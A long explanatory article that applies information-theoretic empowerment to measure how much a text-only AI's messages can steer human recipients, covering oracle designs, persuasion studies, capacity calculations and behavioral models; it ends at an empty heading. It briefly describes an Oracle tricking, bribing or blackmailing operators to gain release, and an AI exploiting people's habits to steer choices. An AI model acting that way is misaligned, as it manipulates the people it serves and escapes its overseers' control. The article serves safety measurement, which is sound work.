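# Modeling human recipients to estimate how much an AI's text can steer outcomes

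## Why a text-only AI needs a model of its recipients

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that can only write affects the world through its recipients, the people who read its text and may act on it. One way to measure this influence is empowerment, which researchers first developed for simulated creatures and robots. Empowerment is roughly the number of different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about through its choice of actions. A robot's actions produce outcomes through physics, which engineers know well, but a text-only AI's messages produce them through people's reactions, which nobody has equations to predict. Estimating the AI's empowerment therefore requires a model of the recipient, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of that model.

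### The oracle proposal

Interest in text-only systems goes back to a proposal to limit a powerful AI to answering questions, in case its aims conflict with human interests. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call such a system an Oracle and describe it as confined to a sealed environment with a single output channel. They warn that even if the seal is perfect, people act on the answers. A capable Oracle might trick, bribe or blackmail its operators, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release.

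Their paper offers two designs. The low-bandwidth Oracle picks from a short list of answers that its designers have judged safe in advance. The counterfactual Oracle may write anything, but it receives reward only in rare, randomly chosen episodes when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system later scores it against events. It therefore gains nothing by swaying a reader.

The counterfactual design removes a motive for influencing people, but the forecasts still influence those who read them, as an experiment in the same paper shows. A small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to forecasts. Once people read a forecast, the company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6, with a forecast of 6, ends up with 7.8. The network's error fell to zero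 on forecasts that nobody read but stayed above zero on those that people read. Predicting the profit that follows a published forecast requires the 70% and 60% figures, which describe investors and customers and can't be found by inspecting the network.

Later work in this line also has to account for how recipients react. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) argues that an oracle's influence is not a defect, because people consult it to be informed, and being informed changes what they do. In the paper's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors also read the answer. Whether the oracle announces 10% or 90%, the announcement makes that probability correct. Which forecasts fulfil themselves depends on how the founder and the investors react. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson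 and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor to the oracle that estimates probabilities and is trained to have no stake in the effects of its estimates. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of a specified harm too far above what it would be if no answer were given. This check also requires a forecast of what people will do with the answer.

People can ignore an AI's advice, but its text can still have a large average effect on them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI moved people's agreement with British policy proposals by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. In a separate experiment, participants who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity. *Individual Disempowerment through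 an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) argues that although a person can ignore advice in a single exchange, the share they follow can drift over a long relationship. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) also reports that AI predictions can influence behavior without coercion, recommendation or any change in incentives.

### Influence in bits

The units come from information theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and ten relays store ten. Shannon set aside what messages mean as irrelevant to the engineering problem. Every quantity below also leaves out meaning, so a bit of influence over someone's lunch counts the same as a bit of influence over an evacuation order.

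Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it. For an outcome X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has 0. A yes/no outcome with probability p of yes has entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells about another. Let M be the message and S′ the later state of the world. If H(S′ | M) is the uncertainty about the state that remains, on average, once one knows the message, then

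I(M; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | M).

This is 0 when the choice of message makes no difference to the outcome. It also depends on how often the sender uses each message, since a sender who only ever says one thing conveys nothing. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest value over all ways of choosing the messages:

C = max over p(m) of I(M; S′).

In general an iterative algorithm finds the maximum; the cases below need only arithmetic.

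In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, applied capacity to agents. They treated a sequence of n actions as the signal that the agent sends and the reading of its sensors n steps later as the signal that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ),

where Aⁿ stands for the n actions that begin at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ for the sensor reading at the end. It is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses.

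For a text-only AI, the channel should be changed to end at the state of the world instead of the agent's own sensors, because the safety question concerns what happens to people, whether or not the AI ever finds out. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) already defines it this way. The actions are now messages, and the channel runs from those messages through the people who read them to later states of the world. The amount of influence depends greatly on how much later those states are. When Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted participants after a median of ten months, the effect of the AI conversations on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

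Empowerment is easy to calculate when the physics is simple. *Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), shows that if every action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. For example, an agent on an open grid that can step north, south, east or west, or stay put, has 3,125 possible sequences of five moves. These end in only 61 different cells, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, about 5.9 bits. Walls would lower the figure, and anyone with a floor plan could calculate by how much.

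A text-only AI has vastly more moves than this agent, and there is no floor plan. The low-bandwidth Oracle handles this by restricting the moves to a list of 32 permitted answers, which caps the capacity at 5 bits per question, whoever the readers are. A chatbot that can write anything has no useful cap of that kind, so any limit on its influence has to come from how recipients respond.

### The response model

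The response model fills the place of the floor plan. It gives the probability of each later state, given the message and the recipient's present state: p(s′ | m, s). It splits into two parts:

p(s′ | m, s) = Σ p(a | m, s) · p(s′ | a, s),

where the sum runs over everything the recipient might do. The first factor is how the text changes what the recipient does. The second is what that action does to the world. They call for different evidence, because a persuasion experiment bears on the first, while the second may depend on voting rules, a market or the wiring of a machine.

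The split assumes that the message affects the outcome only through the recipient's action, which may not hold. Oberman distinguishes the action a message directs from the change in the world that follows when a person complies, and points out that advice can steer how someone carries out an action in more detail than the action's name records. If the model records the action only as "drive", turn-by-turn directions change where the driver ends up without changing the recorded action. Describing actions in enough detail, including the route if it matters, fixes this. If a changed belief is itself an outcome of interest, it should be counted as something the recipient "does".

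The probabilities also have to be causal. Salge and colleagues define the channel by what happens when someone intervenes to set the action, not by what tends to accompany it. Chat logs might show that people who receive advice about moving house often move soon after, but many of them were presumably going to move anyway.

Now suppose a recipient acts with probability 0.55 after message 1 and 0.45 after message 2, and that the later state of interest is simply whether the person acts. Whichever message goes out, the remaining uncertainty about the action is h(0.45), or 0.9928 bits, because h(0.55) is the same number. Only the other term, the overall uncertainty about the action, depends on how often the AI sends each message. That term reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the AI sends each message half the time, since the person then acts in exactly half of all cases. So

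C = 1 − h(0.45) ≈ 0.0072 bits.

An influence of ten percentage points on each recipient's decision carries little information. It would take about 140 such recipients, each deciding independently, to carry one bit in total.

The capacity is 1 bit if a person always obeys, acting after message 1 and never after message 2, and 0 if the person never listens and is equally likely to act after either message. It is also 1 bit for a contrarian who reliably does the opposite, because the AI only has to swap the messages. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a related result, that rewiring a person's interface so that every goal produces the wrong outcome leaves the mutual information between goals and outcomes unchanged.

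The second factor of the response model can completely change the answer. Suppose 1,001 recipients like the one above vote independently on a yes/no question, and the AI sends them all the same message. "Yes" wins more than 99.9% of the time after message 1 and loses more than 99.9% of the time after message 2. The capacity from the message to the result of the vote is about 0.99 bits, although no individual voter is easier to move than before. Conversely, if the action is pressing a disconnected button on a machine, the AI has 0 bits of influence over the machine even if the recipient always obeys.

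All these figures are capacities, the most that any way of choosing the messages could achieve. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses the term effective empowerment for the mutual information between actions and later states under the policy the agent actually follows. Effective empowerment can't exceed the capacity, because the capacity is a maximum over all policies, including the actual one.

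An AI that happens to always send message 1 has an effective empowerment of 0 over the recipient in the example, and no one could infer the 0.0072 from logs of its conversations. Logs also provide too few samples. Song and colleagues estimated effective empowerment for language-model agents in two text-based games, where they could generate 800 runs and compare their estimates with values they computed directly. Nobody can hold the same conversation 800 times with the same person in the same state of mind, so an estimate for human readers must rely on a model of them.

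### What a wrong model costs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that results they compute for a modeled human apply to the actual human only as far as the model is accurate. Capacity estimates can magnify the model's errors. When the probabilities lie near one half, capacity grows with roughly the square of the gap between them, so a model that makes the gap twice its true size roughly quadruples the estimated influence.

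Suppose a reviewer restricts any system whose capacity exceeds 0.01 bits per recipient. The true capacity in the example is 0.0072 bits, which is under the limit. If a response model estimated the probabilities as 0.60 and 0.40, the estimated capacity would be 0.029 bits, and the reviewer would restrict a harmless system. Such an overstatement, where the estimated capacity is above the true one, harms the people who wanted the system's answers.

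The model can also understate a system's influence. Under a stricter limit of 0.005 bits, the same system should fail, but if the model put the probabilities at 0.52 and 0.48, the estimate would be about 0.0012 bits. The system would pass even though its influence is six times the estimate. An understatement is probably harder to catch afterwards than an overstatement, because users who lose a service tend to complain, while nobody has an obvious reason to remeasure a system that has passed.

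## Defining the channel and computing its capacity

Before gathering data, the analyst has to specify which messages the AI may send, how many people receive the message, what the AI knows about them, which outcome to record, and how long after the message to record it. The capacity depends on these choices, so two analysts with the same response model can report values that differ more than a hundredfold if one measures a single reader's decision and the other measures the average decision of a thousand readers.

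### Messages and outcomes

If an AI can only choose from a list of N messages, as the low-bandwidth Oracle does, the channel's capacity is at most log₂ N bits. The number of outcome categories limits capacity in the same way. A chatbot that can write anything still has at most 1 bit of influence over one yes/no decision, and at most log₂ 101, about 6.7 bits, over an answer given as a whole number from 0 to 100.

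Giving the AI another message to choose from never lowers the capacity, since the AI can leave it unused. Testing a few messages therefore gives a lower bound on the capacity when the AI can write anything. For a yes/no outcome, the capacity depends only on the two messages that make the action most and least likely. Adding fifty mild variants of a tested message doesn't change the capacity, but adding one message that works much better than the rest can raise it a lot.

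A coarser record of the outcome can only lower the capacity. This is the data-processing inequality: if a record Z depends on the message M only through the full outcome Y, then

I(M; Z) ≤ I(M; Y).

Suppose an AI can urge people to give to charity A or to charity B. After the message for A, 30% give to A, 20% give to B and half give nothing. After the message for B, the figures for A and B swap. The capacity is 0.0145 bits if an analyst records which charity, if any, each person gave to, but 0 if the analyst records only whether people gave, since half of them give either way. The second figure is calculated correctly, but it leaves out the AI's effect on which charity people choose, which is the only thing the AI can change.

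A sensible record distinguishes the outcomes that matter to whoever will use the estimate. A finer record isn't always better, because it leaves fewer observations in each category, which inflates estimates from small samples, and it can count differences that nobody cares about.

### The time span and what the AI knows

The data-processing inequality also applies over time. If a message affects next month's state only through today's state, its influence next month can't exceed its influence today. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on opinions had fallen to about 15% of its original size after about ten months. Capacity scales with the square of the gap, so about 2% of the bits remain if opinions stay equally spread out.

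However, the inequality compares complete states, which nobody records, so measuring early does not reliably give an upper limit. For example, a person might do nothing visible on the day of a conversation but leave their job three months later. Measuring only same-day actions would put the AI's influence at zero, because the change was still only in the person's mind.

Song and colleagues draw the number of steps to look ahead at random, with near steps more likely than distant ones, instead of choosing a single date. To compute the maximum empowerment in one of their games, they used a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the average look-ahead nine steps. An analyst who applies this method to human recipients still has to decide whether a step is a message, a day or a month.

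Whether an AI has any influence can depend on what it knows about its recipients. Suppose half of the recipients act with probability 0.55 after message 1 and 0.45 after message 2, and the other half do the reverse. If the AI can't tell the two groups apart, a recipient acts with probability 0.5 whichever message it sends, and the capacity is 0. If it can tell them apart, perhaps from earlier conversations, it can send each person the message that makes them more likely to act, and the capacity is back at 0.0072 bits.

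For a text channel, the estimate should condition only on what the AI can observe, which may be less than the analyst knows. If the analyst records each person's group next to their action, the formula gives 0.0072 bits even for the AI that can't tell the groups apart. That AI can't steer anybody, but the result is above zero because anyone who knows the group can partly work out the message from the action. The definition that Song and colleagues use conditions on the present state of the environment. This causes no trouble in a game where the agent sees the whole board, but a person's state includes dispositions that the AI may know nothing about.

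### One recipient or many

One person's decision carries 0.0072 bits about the message when the gap is ten points, as in the opening example. If the AI sends the same message to everyone in a group, each person decides independently, and the analyst records the share who act, the capacity is about 0.069 bits for 10 people, 0.49 bits for 100 and 0.997 bits for 1,000.

The reason is that individual noise averages out. Among 1,000 people the share who act varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, while the choice of message moves it by 10. Anyone who sees the share can tell almost with certainty which message went out. (The majority vote in the earlier example carried slightly less, because the winner of a vote is a coarser record than the count.)

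If the AI picks one of two messages and sends it to everybody, the capacity cannot exceed 1 bit, however many people read it. If the AI instead chooses a message for each of the 1,000 recipients separately, and the outcome is the full list of who acted, the capacities add up to about 7.2 bits. The larger figure doesn't mean more danger, because the 7.2 bits consist of a thousand weak nudges in separately chosen directions, while the 0.997 bits amount to near-complete control over which way the group leans.

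This near-complete control depends heavily on recipients acting independently of one another. Suppose the day's news shifts everyone's probability of acting up or down together, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The share who act then varies with the news as well as the message, and the capacity for 1,000 people falls from 0.997 to about 0.46 bits. Adding recipients barely helps because they all read the same news, and the capacity stays below 0.49 bits even for a million people. Measuring people one at a time and scaling up the result misses this effect, so an estimate for a group needs some evidence of how much its members' behavior varies together.

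### Finding the best mix of messages

In the symmetric examples so far, the best policy is to send each of the two messages half the time. With more messages or less symmetry, the analyst has to search for the best mix. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It needs a finite list of messages, a finite list of outcomes and the probability of each outcome after each message. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (Pinto and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a standard version, which amounts to these steps:

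1. Start with a mix that gives every message some weight, usually equal weights.
2. Compute q(s′), the average distribution of outcomes under that mix.
3. For each message m, compute how far its own outcomes diverge from the average: D(m) = Σ p(s′ | m) log₂ [p(s′ | m) / q(s′)].
4. Multiply the weight of each message by 2 to the power D(m), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop once further rounds can gain almost nothing.

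D(m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when a message's outcomes match the average and grows as they move away from it. The mutual information of a mix of messages is the weighted average of their divergences, so the algorithm shifts weight toward messages with larger divergences.

Take three messages after which a recipient acts with probability 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. Under equal weights the average probability of acting is 0.50. The two outer messages each have a divergence of 0.0290 bits, and the middle one has a divergence of 0, since it leaves the recipient exactly at the average. The mutual information is two thirds of 0.0290, or 0.0194 bits. The first update multiplies the outer weights by about 1.02 and leaves the middle one alone before rescaling, so progress is slow:

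| Updates | Weight of the middle message | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 0.0194 |
| 1 | 32.9% | 0.0195 |
| 100 | 6.3% | 0.0272 |
| 200 | 0.9% | 0.0288 |
| 300 | 0.1% | 0.0290 |

In the limit, the AI never sends the middle message and sends each outer message half the time, which gives a capacity of 0.0290 bits. An AI that sent all three messages equally often would have an effective empowerment about a third below that capacity.

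The analyst doesn't need to know the answer to know when to stop. For any mix, the capacity is at least the mutual information of that mix and at most the largest divergence of any message from the current average:

I(M; S′) ≤ C ≤ max over m of D(m).

The upper bound holds because the outcome distributions of the messages in the best mix are closer, on average, to their own average than to any other distribution. Their average divergence from the current q is therefore at least C, and an average can't exceed its largest term. In the example, the bounds start at 0.0194 and 0.0290, and the gap between them closes as the middle message loses weight. At the optimum, every message in use has a divergence equal to the capacity, and no unused message has a larger one. *On a Proof of the Convergence Speed of a Second-order Recurrence Formula* (2022) notes that this condition is necessary and sufficient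 for the best mix.

The same bound helps judge new messages without starting again. Suppose recipients act with probability 0.58 after a fourth message. Its divergence from the current average of 0.50 is about 0.018 bits, below the current capacity of 0.0290, so adding it can't raise the capacity. A message with a probability of 0.70 has a divergence of 0.119 bits, so the capacity could be as high as 0.119, and rerunning the algorithm gives 0.067. For a yes/no outcome, only the two extreme messages affect the capacity, because divergence grows in both directions away from the average and is therefore always largest for a message at one end.

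Running time is rarely a problem with short lists of messages. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024) gives a bound of log(m)/ε steps for m messages and an error of ε. For three messages and an error of 0.0001 bits, the bound is nearly 16,000 steps, but the example needs about 250. This guarantee covers only the capacity. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) proves that no general stopping rule can guarantee a result close to the best mix of messages. An analyst can therefore report the available influence with a known margin of error, but should be more careful about naming the mix that achieves it.

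### Estimating influence from free text

The algorithm is harder to run on long lists of messages. Pinto and Ribeiro studied a channel that deletes some of the bits it receives, and they used graphics processors and considerable ingenuity to run the algorithm on strings of up to 31 bits, about two billion possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments already allows ten billion two-fragment messages. Pinto and Ribeiro could also calculate every probability from a formula, whereas for a text channel somebody has to measure or model how people respond to each message.

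One option is to group messages into a few types, such as "recommends the treatment" and "advises waiting", and run the algorithm on those. By the data-processing inequality, this gives a lower bound on the capacity, because it leaves out any influence from the choice of words within a type. The other option is to estimate the mutual information directly from sampled conversations.

Estimating influence by counting samples doesn't work, because almost every conversation is unique. If each message appears only once, every message seems to predict its outcome perfectly, and the estimated influence over an evenly split yes/no decision is a full bit even if the recipients ignored every word. If the description of the starting situation is also unique each time, the error reverses. Each situation then has only one message, with nothing to compare it with, so the estimate is 0. Song and colleagues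 saw a similar effect when they reworded the descriptions in a text game, and the average count-based estimate fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011.

Song and colleagues built EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents) to deal with this and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. EELMA works from records of what an agent observed, what it did and what it observed some steps later. It uses an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers and gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. Two descriptions of the same board position therefore get similar numbers, and the estimator can treat them as nearly the same state.

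Further networks then learn to score how well a later state y fits an earlier situation x. In training they face a batch of K later states, one of which really followed x while the others come from other runs, and they learn to give the real one the highest score f. The training objective, called InfoNCE, is a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(X; Y) ≥ E[ log₂ ( e^f(x, y) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(x, yⱼ)) ) ].

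The bound is 0 when x carries no information about what follows, because the networks then do no better than chance, and it approaches log₂ K when they identify the right state every time. It can't exceed log₂ K however strong the true dependence is, so EELMA's batches of 256 limit it to 8 bits.

EELMA trains one set of scores on the situation alone and another on the situation together with the agent's action. It subtracts the first from the second and averages the differences to estimate what the action adds. Each InfoNCE objective is a lower bound, but the difference between the scores can be higher or lower than the true value. Some of the estimates are negative, which is impossible for a true mutual information.

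Song and colleagues checked EELMA on Gridworld, where an agent moves among boxes on a small grid, and on the Tower of Hanoi, where it moves four disks between three rods. Across states, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly computed values, so EELMA is good at identifying which states give the agent more influence. It is less accurate about how much influence they give, with a mean estimate of 0.149 bits against a true 0.134 in Gridworld and 0.223 against 0.295 in the Tower of Hanoi. The Tower of Hanoi estimate is about a quarter too low, an error that hardly matters for ranking systems but could easily matter to a reviewer with a numerical limit.

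The results for reworded game descriptions are harder to interpret. For the Tower of Hanoi, the main comparison gives a root-mean-square error of 0.127 bits with reworded text, but an appendix gives a mean estimate of 0.025 bits against a true mean of 0.295, which is 0.270 bits too low. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the error in the mean, so the two results must use different data or weight the states differently. Conversations with people vary far more than reworded puzzles, so the appendix result is a reason for caution about applying the method to them.

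Asking a language model to estimate empowerment directly is less accurate. Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition of empowerment and a summary of the observed moves, and its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high. Their prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10, though, so some of the excess may come from the scale.

EELMA estimates only effective empowerment. Song and colleagues used Blahut–Arimoto to compute the maximum in their games. A tester who wants to get closer to a chatbot's capacity would have to make it write messages it doesn't normally write, for instance by instructing it to argue for randomly chosen ends. The result would still be a lower bound on the capacity, apart from the estimator's own error.

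### Agents on websites and with simulated customers

Song and colleagues had no directly computed value to compare with EELMA's estimates outside the games, so they compared the estimates with how well agents did their tasks. In WebArena, a benchmark of sandboxed websites, the estimates rose with task performance on three of the four kinds of site, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but showed no clear relation to it on the shopping site. The estimates averaged 0.268 bits when agents entered a valid username or password and −0.094 bits when they entered an invalid one, so they were higher when an agent gained access to more of the site. However, these agents act on web pages rather than people.

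The τ-bench results look closer to a text channel because the agent talks to a simulated airline or shop customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used gpt-4-0613 to play the customer in *τ-bench*, and Song and colleagues mention no human participants in their own runs, so their estimates describe influence over a database and a simulated customer.

Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that only one final state of the database would be correct, and revised them until they saw no ambiguity. If a customer might have chosen either of two payment methods, they specified one. This makes scoring reliable, but it removes the decisions that an AI's text could sway. Most of the influence that EELMA can detect in such a setting comes from the agent's own commands to the database.

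The shop results show why the choice of outcome matters. In the airline tasks, the estimates rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. In the shop, the order reversed because the smaller models invented invalid commands and got various error messages, which EELMA counted as different outcomes. A smaller model that fails in many distinguishable ways can therefore appear more influential than a larger one that fails less.

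In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers were more uniform and more cooperative than the people. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, compared with 15% of the people's. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

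This could bias an estimate of influence in either direction. Uniform customers add less noise, which makes the effect of each message easier to detect and raises the estimate. But customers who volunteer everything at the start leave less for the agent's questions to change, which lowers it. Running EELMA on both simulated and human conversations would show which effect is larger, and the three human conversations per task that Zhou and colleagues collected would be a starting point. Until then, the τ-bench figures are evidence that the estimator can run on dialogue, but very little evidence about how much text influences people. Song and colleagues say their measure doesn't capture influence over others' beliefs and decisions, though the definition could cover it if the recorded states included what people believe and decide.

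### Recipients who remember and reply

So far each recipient has read one message and then acted. In a real conversation, people remember what came before, and the AI reads their replies before it writes again. Suppose a skeptical recipient acts with probability 0.50 whatever the AI recommends, but after one helpful answer the probability becomes 0.60 or 0.40, depending on the recommendation. A single message then has a capacity of 0 bits, but two messages have a capacity of 0.0290 bits, because the AI can be helpful first and recommend afterwards. An experiment with single messages would detect no influence, and the error grows if people rely on the AI more as they use it.

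Multi-step empowerment handles this by treating whole plans as the inputs. A plan fixes what the AI will write after every possible series of replies. If only the final state matters, this is again an ordinary channel, and Blahut–Arimoto applies. But the number of plans grows quickly. If the AI chooses between two messages each turn and the replies are yes or no, five turns involve 31 situations in which the AI must choose, and therefore 2³¹ plans. That is about as many inputs as Pinto and Ribeiro had with their longest strings.

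If the outcome is the whole series of replies, the analyst also has to separate the AI's influence on the person from the person's influence on the AI, because ordinary mutual information includes both. For example, suppose a person ignores the AI and answers yes or no at random for ten turns, while the AI repeats the person's previous answer each time. The AI's messages reveal nine of the ten answers, so the mutual information is at least 9 bits, even though the AI has no influence on the person.

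Directed information removes this error. For messages X and replies Y over n turns it is

I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(Xⁱ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹),

where Xⁱ stands for the messages up to turn i and Yⁱ⁻¹ for the replies before it. Each term measures how much the AI's messages so far help to predict the next reply for someone who already knows the earlier replies. In the example every term is 0. According to Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, the idea goes back to Hans Marko, who wanted a mathematical description of human dialogue in the 1960s and tried his measures on the interaction of two monkeys. James Massey gave it its present form in 1990. Tatikonda and Mitter, in *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback*, use it to characterize the capacity of general channels in which the sender sees what came out.

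A natural model of a recipient with memory is a finite-state channel. The person is in one of a limited number of states, such as trusting or skeptical, and each message produces a reply and may change the state. The capacity is then the number of bits per message over an unlimited conversation. Such channels have no general counterpart to Blahut–Arimoto. *Memory effects can make the transmission capability of a communication channel uncomputable* (Elkouss and Pérez-García, 2016) proves that no algorithm can find the capacity of every finite-state channel with 10 inputs and 62 states to within 0.2 bits. That is a large error, because the outputs in the proof are binary and the capacity therefore lies between 0 and 1. *Shannon Meets Turing* (Boche, Schaefer and Poor, 2020) extends the result to channels with only two inputs, two outputs and two states. *Capacity of Finite State Channels with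 Feedback* (2022) shows that even when the sender sees the replies, no formula with a fixed, finite number of entropy terms gives the capacity in general.

These theorems rule out a method that works for every such channel, but many channels are still solvable. Tsur and colleagues describe an important solvable class, called unifilar channels, in which the current state, the message and the reply together determine the next state. If the sender sees the replies, the capacity equals the best long-run average reward in a step-by-step decision problem, for which standard methods exist. A response model in which trust depends on how many of the last five suggestions the person followed would belong to this class, since the trust level can be read off the conversation, but it would not if trust also drifted with moods that never show in the replies. The analyst can often choose between these two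 models, and may accept a somewhat cruder model of the person to be able to compute the capacity.

The other remedy is to fix the number of turns. The impossibility proofs concern endless conversations, and Elkouss and Pérez-García note that their channels have long memories. Over a fixed number of turns, with finite lists of messages and replies, the capacity is always computable in principle. In practice there are too many plans for the analyst to examine them all, so the result is a lower bound on the AI's influence over that many turns.

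## Behavioral models fitted to human choices

The calculations so far took the response probabilities as given. For simple, repeated decisions, psychologists estimate these probabilities by recording what people choose and fitting a model to the records. They set the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, then test its predictions on choices they left out of the fitting.

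### Noisy choices

People don't always pick the option they value most. Most models describe this with softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann choice because physics uses the same formula. If option a has the value Q(a) to a person, the probability of choosing it is

p(a) = e^(Q(a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the options b. The number τ is the temperature. At a low temperature the person nearly always takes the best option, and at a high temperature the choice is close to random.

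With two options, only the difference in their values matters. Suppose message 1 makes acting worth 10 points more to the recipient than not acting, and message 2 makes it worth 10 points less. At a temperature of 50, the recipient acts with probability 0.55 after message 1 and 0.45 after message 2, as in the opening example, and the capacity is 0.0072 bits. At a temperature of 10, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the capacity is 0.160 bits. At a temperature of 5, the capacity is 0.473 bits. The messages change the recipient's values equally in all three cases, so an error in the temperature directly causes an error in the estimated influence.

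A softmax model with a few parameters needs little data, and researchers often fit one to a single person's choices. But the fitted temperature absorbs whatever the model leaves out. If someone always switches after two disappointments in a row, a model without memory fits the switches as noise, and its temperature comes out too high. An AI that knew the habit could exploit it, so the model's estimate of the AI's influence would be too low.

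*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the fitted noise is hidden structure, using data from 1,392 people who chose between two slot machines. People had one free choice in some games and six in others. Their first free choice was less predictable in the six-choice games, probably because trying the other machine is more useful when more choices remain. The standard model accounts for this lower predictability with a higher level of decision noise.

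Luo and colleagues found that seven kinds of neural network fitted the choices better than the standard model when given the identity of the person choosing. On a scale where 0 means no improvement over a baseline without information and 1 means perfect prediction, the networks scored 0.312 to 0.385 and the standard model scored 0.217. But the networks predicted only 75.9% of first choices in the long games, compared with 81.9% in the short ones. They therefore explained some of the apparent noise, but every network tried left much of it unexplained. Networks that weren't given the person's identity were about as accurate as the standard model, which suggests that including the person's identity helped more than using a flexible formula.

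The same people also made noisier choices in one kind of game than in the other, so a temperature fitted in one situation may not hold in another.

### Learning from reward

Softmax doesn't explain where the values come from. In reinforcement-learning models, people learn them from the rewards that their choices bring. The most common version is Q-learning, which updates the value of the chosen option after each reward r:

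Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (r − Q(a)).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If a person with a learning rate of 0.3 expects 50 points from an option and receives 70, the option's new value is 56. Together with softmax, this update rule gives a complete response model with two parameters. The values are the recipient's current state, so whoever controls the rewards can influence later choices.

These models are popular because each parameter has a clear meaning, a modest number of choices is enough to fit them, and a computer can simulate millions of hypothetical recipients with little compute. Past choices and rewards determine the values, so rounding the values to a finite list makes the recipient a unifilar channel, the solvable kind described above.

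However, people seem to remember more than such a model allows. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted over 150 rounds. The best of the many Q-learning variants they compared had six parameters, including one for forgetting and one for the habit of repeating a choice. It predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, compared with 68.3% for a recurrent neural network and the 25% expected from guessing.

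Replacing the simple model's parts with small networks, one at a time, showed what it lacked. Allowing any formula for updating the chosen option's value raised the accuracy only to 60.8%, so the update formula wasn't the problem. Letting the update also depend on the values of the other options raised it to 65.4%. Adding a separate memory of past rewards and choices raised it to 68.3%, the same as the recurrent network.

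The simple model got the direction of one effect wrong. When people had chosen the same option twice, they were more likely to stay with it if the second reward was larger than the first. A model based on running averages predicts the opposite, because for a given latest reward, a larger earlier one raises the average. An AI that planned with this model would sometimes present good and bad results in the wrong order. The finding comes from one simple task, and Eckstein and colleagues fitted a single model to everybody, so differences between people may explain part of the network's advantage. Still, the finding is a good reason not to rely on a Q-learning model just because it is easy to compute with.

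### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a person's history one step at a time. At each step it updates an internal state, which is a list of numbers, using the last choice, the reward that followed and what the person sees now. It then outputs softmax probabilities for the next choice. The network learns from the data what people remember, so the analyst doesn't have to decide this in advance.

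This flexibility requires more data. Eckstein and colleagues had 617,871 choices and gave each person different payoffs to make the data more varied, and the network outperformed the simple model by a wider margin as they added data. *mini-psych-agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network for each of 25 psychological tasks, using only tasks with data from more than 500 people. In the 23 tasks with distinct options, the networks beat random guessing on new people by an average of 37.6 percentage points. Smaller samples can work if the network is also small. *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) fitted recurrent networks to the choices of 101 people.

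Predicting a person's next choice is easier than what a response model is needed for. Cao and colleagues point out that when each prediction is made from a real person's history, the model's mistakes never build up. A steering AI also creates situations that were rare or absent in the data. A better test is to have a system use the model to steer people and check whether they respond as the model predicts.

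### Steering people with a fitted network

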